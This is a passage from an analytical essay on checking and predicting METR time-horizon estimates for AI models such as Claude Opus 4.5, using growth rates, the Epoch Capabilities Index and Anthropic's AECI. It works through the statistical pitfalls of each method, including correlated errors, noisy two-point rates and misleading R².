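For Opus 4.5, 289 divided by 27 is 10.7, which gives a slope of about 0.58. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 173 divided by 32 is 5.4, which gives a slope of about 0.82. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by a third for Opus 4.5 and by about 43% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

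The two curves cross at a task length of about 49 minutes, where both models have a 74% chance of success. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is ahead on shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones, so Opus 4.5 has the higher 50% horizon but the lower 80% horizon. If Opus 4.5's curve had the same slope as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, its 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of 146 minutes instead of 289, and its 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 53 minutes instead of 27.

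The 80% horizon of 27 minutes is not independent evidence against the 50% horizon of 289 minutes, but it is a reason to check the slope of the fitted curve. Commenters on the post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two horizons used to rise together and had recently diverged, and one passed on a friend's suggestion that noise had inflated the newest 50% figures. This is plausible, since a flatter curve can inflate the 50% horizon. But a forecaster who makes this argument has already used the 80% horizon as evidence about the slope, and can't count it again as an independent estimate of the model's ability.

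The model's accuracy on METR's tasks is slightly more useful because it doesn't depend on the slope of the fitted curve. If accuracy jumps less than the 50% horizon does, the curve fit may have exaggerated the model's progress. Accuracy can't be used to rule out a lucky choice of tasks, since tasks that happen to suit the model raise both numbers.

### How many checks are there really?

Suppose a forecaster has k comparisons, and each gives an estimate of how far the new model is ahead. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. If the errors were unrelated, the average of n estimates would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent checks:

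n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Four checks with a correlation of 0.7 count as 4 divided by 3.1, or about 1.3 independent checks. Adding more checks with the same correlation hardly helps. Ten count as about 1.4, and no number of them can count as more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the correlation were 0.3, four checks would count as about 2.1.

The r in this formula is the correlation between *errors*, while the published figures are correlations between *scores*. Benchmark scores correlate at around 0.7 partly because the benchmarks measure the same ability, which is what the forecaster wants, and their errors could still be unrelated. Using 0.7 for r is therefore an assumption. It is probably too high for an agentic coding suite and a maths test run by different groups, and too low for two statistics from the same METR runs.

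To estimate r properly, a forecaster would use each comparison to predict the METR horizons of earlier models, record the errors, and correlate them between comparisons. There isn't enough data to do this well. With 13 models and a measured correlation of 0.7, the confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.90, so four checks could be worth as many as 2.3 independent ones or as few as 1.1. The formula also assumes that all the checks are equally accurate and equally related, so it is safer to merge checks from the same runs before counting. In the running example, that leaves the coding suite and the ECI, which count as 1.2 independent checks at a correlation of 0.7.

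Sha and Zhao use a similar-looking measure called effective dimensionality. If all pairs of scores have the same correlation r, it equals k/(1 + (k − 1)r²) for k scores, so four scores correlated at 0.7 have an effective dimensionality of 1.6. This describes how many separate directions the scores vary in, not how much error averaging removes, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. The six benchmarks on a well-known leaderboard have an effective dimensionality of about 1.7. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

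### The acceleration of 2024

The best-known use of the ECI to check METR concerns a trend. METR's time horizons began to grow faster around 2024. *METR Time Horizons* raises the concern that this might be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, since the suite measures only coding and AI companies focus disproportionately on coding. It therefore compares the trend with the ECI, which covers many more subjects, and finds that the ECI's growth rate also roughly doubled in early 2024.

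A critic of both measures objects that the same artefact could have affected each of them. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new "reasoning" models of the time were good at, so adding these benchmarks to a composite index tilts it towards those models' strengths. The critic also estimates that the newer benchmarks are about one and a half times as sharp as the older ones, meaning that a given improvement in ability raises scores on them more steeply. The ECI's statistical model is designed to allow for such differences, but it assumes that scores on every benchmark rise with ability along a curve of the same basic shape.

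METR's suite contains a similar join between its shortest tasks, which are single actions that take a few seconds, and its longer ones, which require many steps. If a model's chance of getting a single step right rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing a task with 20 steps that must all succeed rises from 36% to 67%. Steady progress could therefore look like an acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks and started on the long ones, which happened at about the time in question. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could also distort the result, since the best models crossed it between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025.

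The sanity check addresses the worry that prompted it, because a fault peculiar to METR, such as a few badly chosen tasks, would not have made the ECI speed up as well. But it doesn't rule out a cause common to both. The critic suggests that researchers began to set reasoning tests just as developers began to release reasoning models. Ruling that out would require a benchmark that stayed the same throughout and always had room for improvement. The critic mentions one candidate, WeirdML, which shows no acceleration, but a single benchmark isn't enough to decide the question. For now, the agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons is much weaker support for the 2024 acceleration than two independent measurements would be.

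The objection has less force against the check on Opus 4.5, which looks for a disagreement. An artefact that raises both measures can't explain why only one of them jumped. If the errors in two measures each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is r, the difference between the errors has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − r)). This is 1.41σ when the errors are uncorrelated but only 0.77σ when their correlation is 0.7, because the shared error cancels out. Shared error therefore makes a given gap between two measures less likely to be noise, although it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. A forecaster can doubt that the ECI confirms the acceleration of 2024 and still use it to question METR's figure for Opus 4.5.

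## Comparing rates of progress: the Claude Opus 4.5 check

The forecaster compared Opus 4.5's scores by converting them into months. Anthropic has several lines of models, including Sonnet and the larger, more expensive Opus. He measured how fast the Sonnet line had improved on a benchmark and assumed that the Opus line was improving equally fast. He then calculated when an Opus model should have reached Opus 4.5's score. If that date fell after Opus 4.5's release, the model was ahead of schedule. He did the modelling with GPT-5.2 in a private workspace and couldn't share the session, but he described the method well enough for others to repeat it.

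### The calculation

The horizons below are METR's estimates on TH1, the version of its task suite it was using in December. The release dates and ECI values come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Release (2025) | 50% horizon in minutes (confidence interval) | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 56 (28–94) | 141.63 |
| Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 75 (38–132) | 142.30 |
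| Opus 4 | 22 May | 86 (44–144) | 143.06 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 114 (56–215) | 143.84 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 122 (59–252) | 146.42 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 289 (110–1,268) | 149.93 |

Sonnet 4.5 came out 130 days after Sonnet 4, and in that time the line's horizon grew from 75 to 122 minutes, which is a doubling every 185 days. Opus 4.5 came out 186 days after Opus 4. If the Opus line grew at the Sonnet rate for that long, then

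expected horizon = 86 × (122/75)^(186/130) ≈ 172 minutes

METR reported 289. At the Sonnet rate, the Opus line would have needed another 138 days to get from 172 to 289, so Opus 4.5 was about 4.5 months ahead. In general,

months ahead = doubling time in months × log₂(reported horizon / expected horizon)

The forecaster used logarithms here because horizons grow exponentially. He treated accuracy and the ECI as growing linearly, so for those he divided the gap in points by the points the Sonnet line gained per month.

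If Opus had kept its lead over Sonnet, an Opus model released on the same day as Sonnet 4.5 would have had a horizon of about 140 minutes. Only the remaining 32 minutes of the predicted horizon come from extrapolating Sonnet's growth over the next 56 days.

METR's first-published values were slightly lower than the ones in the table. *tdko's Shortform*, a thread that follows METR's announcements, lists 80 minutes for Opus 4 and 113 for Sonnet 4.5, and a commenter there gives 68 for Sonnet 4. With these values, the expected horizon is about 165 minutes and Opus 4.5 is 4.7 months ahead, so using them hardly changes the result.

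### The other measures

The forecaster repeated this for four other measures. The last column shows what Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would have been if the model had been exactly as far ahead on METR's tasks as on each measure. He published the 200- and 226-minute figures, and the two below them follow from the same formula.

| Measure | Position against the Sonnet rate | Equivalent 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
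| METR's 50% horizon | 4.5 months ahead | 289 minutes |
| METR's accuracy | 2.4 months ahead | 226 minutes |
| ECI | 1.3 months ahead | 200 minutes |
| SWE-bench | On target (about a week behind) | 168 minutes |
| METR's 80% horizon | 1 month behind | 154 minutes |

We can convert months to minutes by starting at the expected 172 minutes and doubling every 6.1 months. For the ECI, 1.3 months gives 172 × 2^(1.3/6.1), or about 200 minutes.

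The SWE-bench comparison used the "Bash Only" leaderboard, where the SWE-bench team runs every model on the same 500 tasks with the same minimal harness, which offers little more than a command line. Differences between harnesses therefore don't affect the comparison.

The 50% horizon was the outlier. The forecaster guessed that Opus 4.5 was really about one month ahead overall and put its 50% horizon at 190 to 210 minutes, depending on how much weight the accuracy gain is given. He estimated that this was around the 15th to 20th percentile of METR's interval, close enough for chance to explain the difference. For the 80% horizon, he expected about 28 minutes at the Sonnet rate and guessed 29, while METR's estimate was 27. Being "one month behind" on this measure is a difference of about a minute, and the measure isn't independent of the 50% horizon.

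His revision implies slower progress. Going from Opus 4's 86 minutes to 289 minutes in 186 days means doubling every three and a half months. He calculated that his range implied doubling every five to six months since Opus 4. Using METR's published values, his range implies slightly faster doubling, every 4.7 to 5.3 months. Either way, the result is much weaker evidence of a sudden acceleration.

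He also expected Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to get high 50% horizons, because of the mix of tasks in METR's suite rather than a jump in capability. This fits awkwardly with his conclusion that Opus 4.5's result was due to chance. If the mix favours all the newest models, Opus 4.5 wasn't especially lucky, and the problem is closer to a measurement artefact. The months-ahead figures can't distinguish chance from an artefact, since either would produce a high METR result and ordinary scores elsewhere.

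The Sonnet line gained 4.12 ECI points in 130 days, and at that rate Opus 4.5 should have scored 148.95. Epoch AI's table lists it at 149.93, which puts it 1.0 month ahead instead of the forecaster's 1.3. The forecaster may have used an earlier edition of the index, whose values change as Epoch AI adds data. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. Each of the four ECI values has an interval of roughly three points either way. If their errors were independent, the gap between expected and reported ECI would be about 1 point, plus or minus 7, and 7 points is more than seven months of progress at the Sonnet rate. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the models are scored on many of the same tests and so share some of the error, but the estimate is still much less precise than "1.3 months ahead" suggests.

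### One rate for two lines

The calculation assumes that Opus and Sonnet improve at the same rate. The release of Opus 4.1 in August allows a small test of this. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, the horizon rose from 86 to 114 minutes in 75 days, a doubling every 184 days, compared with every 185 days for Sonnet. Starting the projection from Opus 4.1 instead of Opus 4 therefore gives almost the same expected horizon, about 173 minutes.

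Such close agreement must be partly luck, given the intervals on all these estimates, and it doesn't appear on the ECI. On that index, Opus 4.1 was only 0.78 points above Opus 4, a rate of improvement about a third of the Sonnet rate. If the forecaster had started his ECI projection from Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 would have been 2.7 months ahead, equivalent to a 50% horizon of about 234 minutes. The method doesn't determine which starting model is right. Opus 4.1 is more recent, but Opus 4 was released on the same day as the Sonnet model that begins the comparison.

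The rate need not come from Sonnet at all. METR fits trends to the record-setting models from all companies, and its growth rates over different periods give very different expectations when applied to Opus 4's 86 minutes:

| Source of the growth rate | Doubling time | Expected horizon for Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's TH1 trend since 2019 | 196 days | 166 minutes |
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 185 days | 172 minutes |
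| METR's TH1 trend since 2023 | 165 days | 188 minutes |
| METR's TH1 trend since 2024 | 109 days | 281 minutes |

At the last of these rates, the Opus 4.5 result is not anomalous. It would be unfair to rely on that rate, though, because METR's TH1 data runs through November 2025 and the fit probably includes Opus 4.5 itself. Including a result in the fit pulls the trend toward it and makes it look less surprising. Still, someone who already believed that progress had sped up in 2024 had less reason to be surprised by 289 minutes than someone who believed in the seven-month doubling.

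### A rate from two noisy points

The forecaster's rate depends on just two horizons, each uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. The horizon grew by a factor of 1.6 between them, which is less than the error in either. METR says in its note on limitations that the long-run slope matters more than any one model's exact horizon. An error of a factor of two has little effect on that slope because the horizons range over several orders of magnitude, but over a few months the error can be larger than the growth being measured.

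How much error the expected 172 minutes carries depends on the log SD of each input, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the estimate. For a 95% interval, this is roughly the logarithm of the upper limit divided by the lower one, divided by 3.92. It comes to 0.32 for Sonnet 4, 0.37 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.30 for Opus 4. If the errors were independent, the log SD of the expected horizon would be

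√(0.30² + (186/130)² × (0.32² + 0.37²)) ≈ 0.76

The Sonnet errors count for more than the Opus error because the method extrapolates 130 days of growth to 186 days. The 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.76 either way on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 4.4. The expected horizon is 172 minutes, so the range is roughly 40 to 765 minutes.

That range is too wide because all three models attempted the same tasks, so they share some of their error. In its note, METR describes the error bars for comparisons between models as "a bit smaller" for this reason, but gives no number. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the range would be about 67 to 442 minutes, which still includes 289.

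An error in a single input could be enough to make Opus 4.5 look ahead of schedule. It would have been exactly on schedule if Sonnet 4.5's horizon had been 175 minutes instead of 122, or if Sonnet 4's had been 52 instead of 75. Both values are well within METR's intervals. An underestimate for Sonnet 4.5 is especially damaging because it lowers both the expected horizon for Opus 4.5 and the estimated growth rate, and at a lower growth rate the same gap in minutes equals more months of progress.

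The comparison measures have the same problem. If four scores have equal and independent errors, the standard error of the gap between the expected and reported scores is about 2.5 times that of a single score. A SWE-bench score of around 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so the standard error of the gap would be about 5 points. The real figure should be lower because every model attempts the same 500 tasks, but a model that is a week behind schedule still can't be distinguished from one that is modestly ahead.

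### The Sonnet 4.5 re-run

A month later, METR published a second measurement of Sonnet 4.5. METR was moving from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see whether the move affected scores, it ran five models on the old TH1 tasks using both. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes on Vivaria to 164 on Inspect, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270.

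Substituting 164 for 122 changes the verdict:

86 × (164/75)^(186/130) ≈ 263 minutes

The doubling time drops from 185 days to 115, and Opus 4.5's lead shrinks from 4.5 months to half a month. Using Inspect for Opus 4.5's own figure as well reduces the lead to less than a week.

This calculation mixes results from two infrastructures, since METR didn't re-run Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 on the old tasks with Inspect. If Inspect suits the newer Claude models better than Vivaria did, some of the apparent growth from 75 to 164 minutes comes from the change of software.

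METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both Vivaria and Inspect, and its horizon was 56 minutes on Vivaria and 59 on Inspect. One can therefore measure Sonnet's growth from 3.7 to 4.5 within a single infrastructure and project it forward 56 days to Opus 4.5's release. On Vivaria, the expected horizon is about 149 minutes and the reported one is 289, which puts Opus 4.5 ahead by 6 months. On Inspect, the expected horizon is about 214 minutes and the reported one is 270, which puts it ahead by 1.6 months. This method ignores any lead that Opus models have over Sonnet models, so it exaggerates the anomaly in both cases. But the anomaly is almost three quarters smaller on Inspect than on Vivaria, and neither estimate mixes results from the two infrastructures.

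It isn't clear why Sonnet 4.5 did better the second time. When METR compared the two sets of results task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference, and both had done better on Vivaria. So there is no good evidence that Inspect favours Sonnet 4.5, and its gain of a third may be due to chance variation between attempts. The published confidence intervals overstate how much a re-run should vary because, as METR points out, they also cover the choice of tasks, which was identical in both runs.

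Luck in the attempts doesn't cancel out between models, because each model has its own good and bad runs even on shared tasks. The three Claude models that METR ran twice give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If the changes in their horizons are typical, the ratio of reported to expected horizon would have a 95% range of about a factor of 1.8 either way, even if all the error from task selection cancels. The actual ratio, 289 to 172, is about 1.7, so the anomaly is about as large as re-running the same tests could produce. Three pairs of runs are far too few for a firm estimate, though, and Sonnet 4.5 contributes most of the variation.

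The re-run supports the forecaster's view that chance could explain the gap. But he assumed that chance had affected Opus 4.5's score, and the re-run suggests that a good part of the effect may have been on Sonnet 4.5's. If so, his figure of 190 to 210 minutes is too low, because he based it on a rate that was too low.

### A better version

Estimating the growth rate from more models would make the check less fragile. A least-squares fit to the five earlier Claude models in the first table, with a single growth rate but separate starting levels for Sonnet and Opus, gives a doubling time of 192 days and an expected horizon for Opus 4.5 of 169 minutes, nearly the same as before. With independent errors, the range is about 80 to 365 minutes instead of 40 to 765. Replacing Sonnet 4.5's 122 minutes with 164 raises the expected horizon to 205 minutes, compared with 263 under the two-point method.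 Opus 4.5 is still ahead of schedule, by 4.9 months with the 122-minute value and 2.3 months with the 164-minute value.

This still leaves 289 minutes inside the range. So the larger fit supports the forecaster's impression that Opus 4.5's result was high and his suspicion that chance was the reason, but it doesn't support an estimate as narrow as 190 to 210 minutes.

The choice of models can also affect the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* addresses this by preparing its data in four ways. One keeps only models that set a record on release, and another keeps the mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. Under the second rule, someone would have to decide whether Opus 4.1 counts, and that decision moves the ECI result from 1.0 to 2.7 months. Reporting the result under each rule would show readers how much it depends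 on the choice of models.

Uncertainty should be carried through the whole calculation, including the comparison measures. For METR's horizons, that means refitting all the Claude models to each resampled set of tasks and recalculating the months ahead each time, which avoids having to guess how the models' errors are correlated. METR has published its data for both TH1 and its successor, so an outsider could do this. The ECI and SWE-bench need similar treatment, since a three-month gap between two measures means little if each could be off by four months.

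The forecaster should fix the measures, the starting model and the weights before seeing the headline result. He chose his after METR's announcement. His figures ranged from one month behind to 2.4 months ahead, and he settled on one month ahead by judgement. Someone who wanted to defend the 289 minutes could have started from Opus 4.1, left out the 80% horizon and given more weight to METR's accuracy, and would have got an estimate above 226 minutes. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, a commenter on the thread kept by tdko made a cruder projection that if Opus kept its lead over Sonnet, an Opus 4.5 would have about the same horizon as GPT-5, then 137 minutes. That projection left out any growth after Sonnet 4.5 and fell far short of METR's figure, but nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result.

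## Predicting the headline measure from a composite index

The growth-rate check based its expected horizon for Opus 4.5 on a few earlier Claude models. With a composite index, a forecaster can use every model that METR has measured. The forecaster plots the models' horizons against their index scores, fits a line, and reads off the horizon for the new model's score. This method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't matter whether Opus and Sonnet improve at the same rate. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the index measures the new model and how closely horizons follow the line.

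### How the ECI joins benchmarks

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. METR fits the same kind of curve to task lengths, but it knows the lengths beforehand. Epoch AI has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of scores.

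The slope determines how large a change in capability a given change in score indicates. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Moving from an ECI of 140 to 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). The same gain in percentage points therefore indicates a smaller gain in capability on ARC-AGI. Both curves flatten near 0% and 100%.

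An old model and a new one may have no useful benchmark in common, because recent benchmarks are too hard for the old model and earlier ones are too easy for the new one. Models from the period in between connect them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. On the easier one, the old model scores 50% and an intermediate model scores 88%, which puts the intermediate model about 10 points higher on the index, since ln(0.88/0.12)/0.2 is about 10. On the harder one, the intermediate model scores 12% and the new model scores 50%, which is another 10 points, so the new model is about 20 points above the old one. In practice, many models link the benchmarks, and their scores also determine the slopes.

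*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. METR's time horizons aren't among the 38, and Epoch AI accepts only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, so there is little risk that the index already contains the result a forecaster wants to check.

The scores determine only the models' relative positions. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to anchor the scale at two points, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two values have no uncertainty because they are set by choice, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

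Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It reports 90% intervals, while METR reports 95% intervals. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 an ECI of 147.06, with an interval from 145.34 to 148.51. An earlier Epoch AI table lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with an interval more than twice as wide, from 151.54 to 158.38.

Each new result also changes the whole fit, so a model's ECI can change without anyone testing it again. Opus 4.5 had an ECI of 149.93 in the table behind the growth-rate check, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a later comparison page, lists it at 152. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154 to 153, so the gap between the two models shrank from four points to one.

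### From index points to hours

To predict METR's horizons, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured and keeping the other 40% to check the fit. The R² was 0.85, and the line was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

C is on the paper's original scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The horizon doubles each time C rises by ln 2/3.69, or 0.19. The two models are 0.84 apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a doubling takes about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI rounds this relationship to 5 points per doubling at the time of the ECI's launch. A forecaster can use that rule without fitting anything:

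predicted horizon = known horizon × 2^(difference in ECI / 5)

GPT-5 is an obvious starting point because its ECI of 150 is almost the same as Opus 4.5's 149.93 in the earlier table. The rule then predicts about the same horizon for Opus 4.5 as for GPT-5, which is less than half the 289 minutes METR reported for Opus 4.5. Starting from earlier Claude models gives higher predictions.

| Starting model | Its 50% horizon in minutes | ECI points to Opus 4.5 | Predicted horizon for Opus 4.5 |
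| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 137 | −0.07 | 136 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 8.30 | 177 minutes |
| Sonnet 4 | 75 | 7.63 | 216 minutes |
| Opus 4 | 86 | 6.87 | 223 minutes |
| Opus 4.1 | 114 | 6.09 | 265 minutes |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 3.51 | 198 minutes |

The geometric mean of the five Claude-based predictions is 214 minutes. METR's figure is 35% higher, rather than more than twice as high.

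Claude models evidently do better on METR's tasks than other models with the same ECI, as the Claude component in Epoch AI's data had suggested. On Epoch AI's comparison page, Opus 4.5 scored 77% on SWE-bench Verified, against 74% for GPT-5.2 and 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. It was behind on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 86% against 91% for GPT-5.2 and 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, and on chess puzzles, with 14% against 48% for GPT-5.2. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar pattern for Sonnet 4.5, which did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability score predicted.

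A narrower index might give a better prediction. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a software version that keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates each model's capability from software benchmarks alone. This version is closer to the kind of work METR tests, but it is noisier because a model needs only two software benchmarks to get a score.

### Why a high R² is not enough

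R² compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the horizons. If the total spread has a log SD of S, the scatter has a log SD of

S × √(1 − R²)

If a sample's horizons are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.5's 289 minutes, the standard deviation of their natural logs, S, is about 1.24. An R² of 0.92 then leaves a scatter of 0.35, so a 95% range runs from about half the predicted horizon to double it. If the sample went back to GPT-2's two seconds, S would be 2.6, and the same R² would leave a scatter of 0.74, so the 95% range would extend by a factor of more than four in each direction. Adding old, weak models to the sample can therefore raise R² without improving predictions for new models.

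In December 2025, the models of interest had time horizons ranging from about 137 minutes (GPT-5) to 289 minutes (Opus 4.5), a factor of 2.1. Even a scatter of 0.35 would make an index nearly useless for ranking them.

The paper's own line illustrates this. The predictions below come from putting its published capability scores into its formula.

| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | METR's estimate | METR's estimate ÷ prediction |
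| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes | 0.76 |
| o3 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes | 0.87 |
| Opus 4 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 minutes | 56 minutes | 1.5 |

The typical error (the root mean square of the four logarithmic errors) is 0.43. Differences in reasoning settings between METR's runs and the paper's data may explain some of it. But both Claude models are above the line and both OpenAI models are below it, so the error isn't all random.

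R² is also unreliable in small samples. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had an R² of 0.97 on about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon every time. It would be strange if a maths benchmark really predicted horizons on METR's coding tasks almost perfectly while a coding benchmark had no predictive value.

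The paper also held out models at random, so most of them probably resemble the models used to fit the line. A record-setting model is harder to predict because it lies at or beyond the end of the line. A more realistic test would fit only the older models and predict the newer ones, as Epoch AI later did when it compared curves for the trend over time.

### Forecasts and their outcomes

METR can take some time to measure a new model and skips some releases, so several people have used an index to predict the result. Epoch AI did so in December 2025, predicting 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Opus 4.5, with an R² of 0.92, according to a short news item by Mordi on the website AIgazine. The item wrongly describes the time horizon as the number of hours a model can keep working, so it isn't the most careful source. Its figure for Opus 4.5 is at least plausible, since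 the five-point rule gives 2.3 hours when applied to GPT-5.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours, almost twice the prediction. The December ranking also depended partly on the edition of the index. The prediction for Gemini 3 Pro was 1.9 times the one for Opus 4.5, but the one-point gap between the two models in the later ECI values implies a difference of only about 15%. The later values also put GPT-5.2 first, at 155.

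#### The February forecast

In February 2026, another forecaster tried to predict the horizons of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had just come out. In a poll, the forecaster's Twitter followers predicted an average of 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex. Some of the new models' scores were on benchmarks that the ECI didn't include, so the forecaster added four of these and refitted the index on ten benchmarks of agentic work or difficult reasoning. The regression used eight models, all released in 2025 after o3, and gave the most capable up to twice the weight of the least capable.

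The line fitted the eight models well. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were close to it, although Gemini 3 Pro was 18.5% below. Claude models as a group were slightly below the line and several OpenAI models were above it, the reverse of the pattern with the general index. A likely reason is that an index made largely of agentic benchmarks already includes Claude's advantage at agentic work. A forecaster therefore can't reuse one index's correction for Claude models with another index.

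The new models were hard to place on the line. Codex had three usable scores and Opus 4.6 had four, but the only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line. Codex scored 65% on it and Opus scored 63%. Yet the regression put Codex close to the crowd's prediction and Opus much higher, mainly because Opus had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, the most difficult benchmark in the fit.

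*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. The method then also overestimates the capability of the first model to do well. A score of s implies a capability of D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α, so an error in the difficulty D produces an equal error in the capability. If D is 8 points too high on a benchmark that supplies a quarter of the evidence about a model, the model's index will be 2 points too high and its predicted horizon about 32% too long.

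Shortly after the forecast, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including another very high one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding these scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. Opus 4.6 had a score only on ARC-AGI-2 of these two, and Codex only on SWE-Bench Pro, so the refit put Codex slightly ahead of Opus even though neither had any new scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with a predicted 11 hours, again because of ARC-AGI-2.

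The forecaster also worried that developers publish the scores that make their models look best. Anthropic had published a score for ARC-AGI-2 but not for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had released Codex almost immediately after Opus 4.6 and might have chosen benchmarks on which it expected to win. Many of the older models' scores came from independent evaluators, so selective reporting would make the new models look better relative to the line. The forecaster trusted Google's list of scores more because it was longer and included a fairly weak result.

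Epoch AI acknowledges the same risk and tries to reduce it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. But that takes time, and selective reporting is most harmful in the first days after a release, when a consistency check would be most useful.

Because of these doubts, the forecaster's first personal guess was perhaps 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for Codex. METR later estimated 14.5 hours for Opus, then corrected this to 12. The 14.5-hour estimate is the fairer comparison because the forecaster had fitted the line to horizons from before the correction. The result was above the crowd's prediction, as the regression had suggested. This doesn't show that ARC-AGI-2 deserved so much weight, because METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 also included 8.7 hours.

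#### Predictions from Anthropic's index

Anthropic introduced the AECI in Claude Mythos Preview's system card, a document on testing and risks that accompanies a model. The AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The added results reduce the problem of missing scores, but outsiders can't check the inputs. Anthropic also published the values only as points on a chart.

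In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI extracted the values from the chart and regressed the logarithm of METR's horizons on them. For the 50% horizon, R² was above 0.99. The predicted 50% horizons were 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, and the predicted 80% horizons were 2.6 and 5.5 hours.

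The post also points out an error in the first AECI chart. Anthropic had assigned the score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI assigns it to the original June version. Anthropic corrected this in the next system card. The error doesn't affect a forecast if the forecaster fits the line to values from the same chart, because the line adjusts to the scale. But putting those AECI values into a formula based on the ECI would give the wrong horizon.

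For Opus 4.8, Anthropic based the AECI on 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25. The values for earlier models also changed slightly, so the consultant repeated the regression in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. The prediction for Opus 4.7 fell 18% to 15.4 hours, and the one for Mythos Preview fell 16% to 33.8 hours. These changes are larger than an R² above 0.99 had suggested, because R² measures how well the line fits one set of index values, not how much the predictions change when the index uses different benchmarks.

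The table compares all these predictions for Anthropic's models with METR's results.

| Model | Source of the prediction | Predicted horizon | METR's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | ECI | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Opus 4.6 | Extended ECI, adjusted by judgement | 8.7 hours | 14.5 hours, later corrected to 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | AECI | 18.8 hours, revised to 15.4 | Prediction too close to the 16-hour limit for a good test |
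| Mythos Preview, launch version | AECI | 40.3 hours, revised to 33.8 | Early version only: above 16 hours, unreliable |
| Opus 4.8 | AECI | 20.0 hours | Prediction beyond the reliable range |
| Mythos Preview, 80% horizon | AECI | 5.5 hours, revised to 4.6 | Early version only: 3.1 hours |

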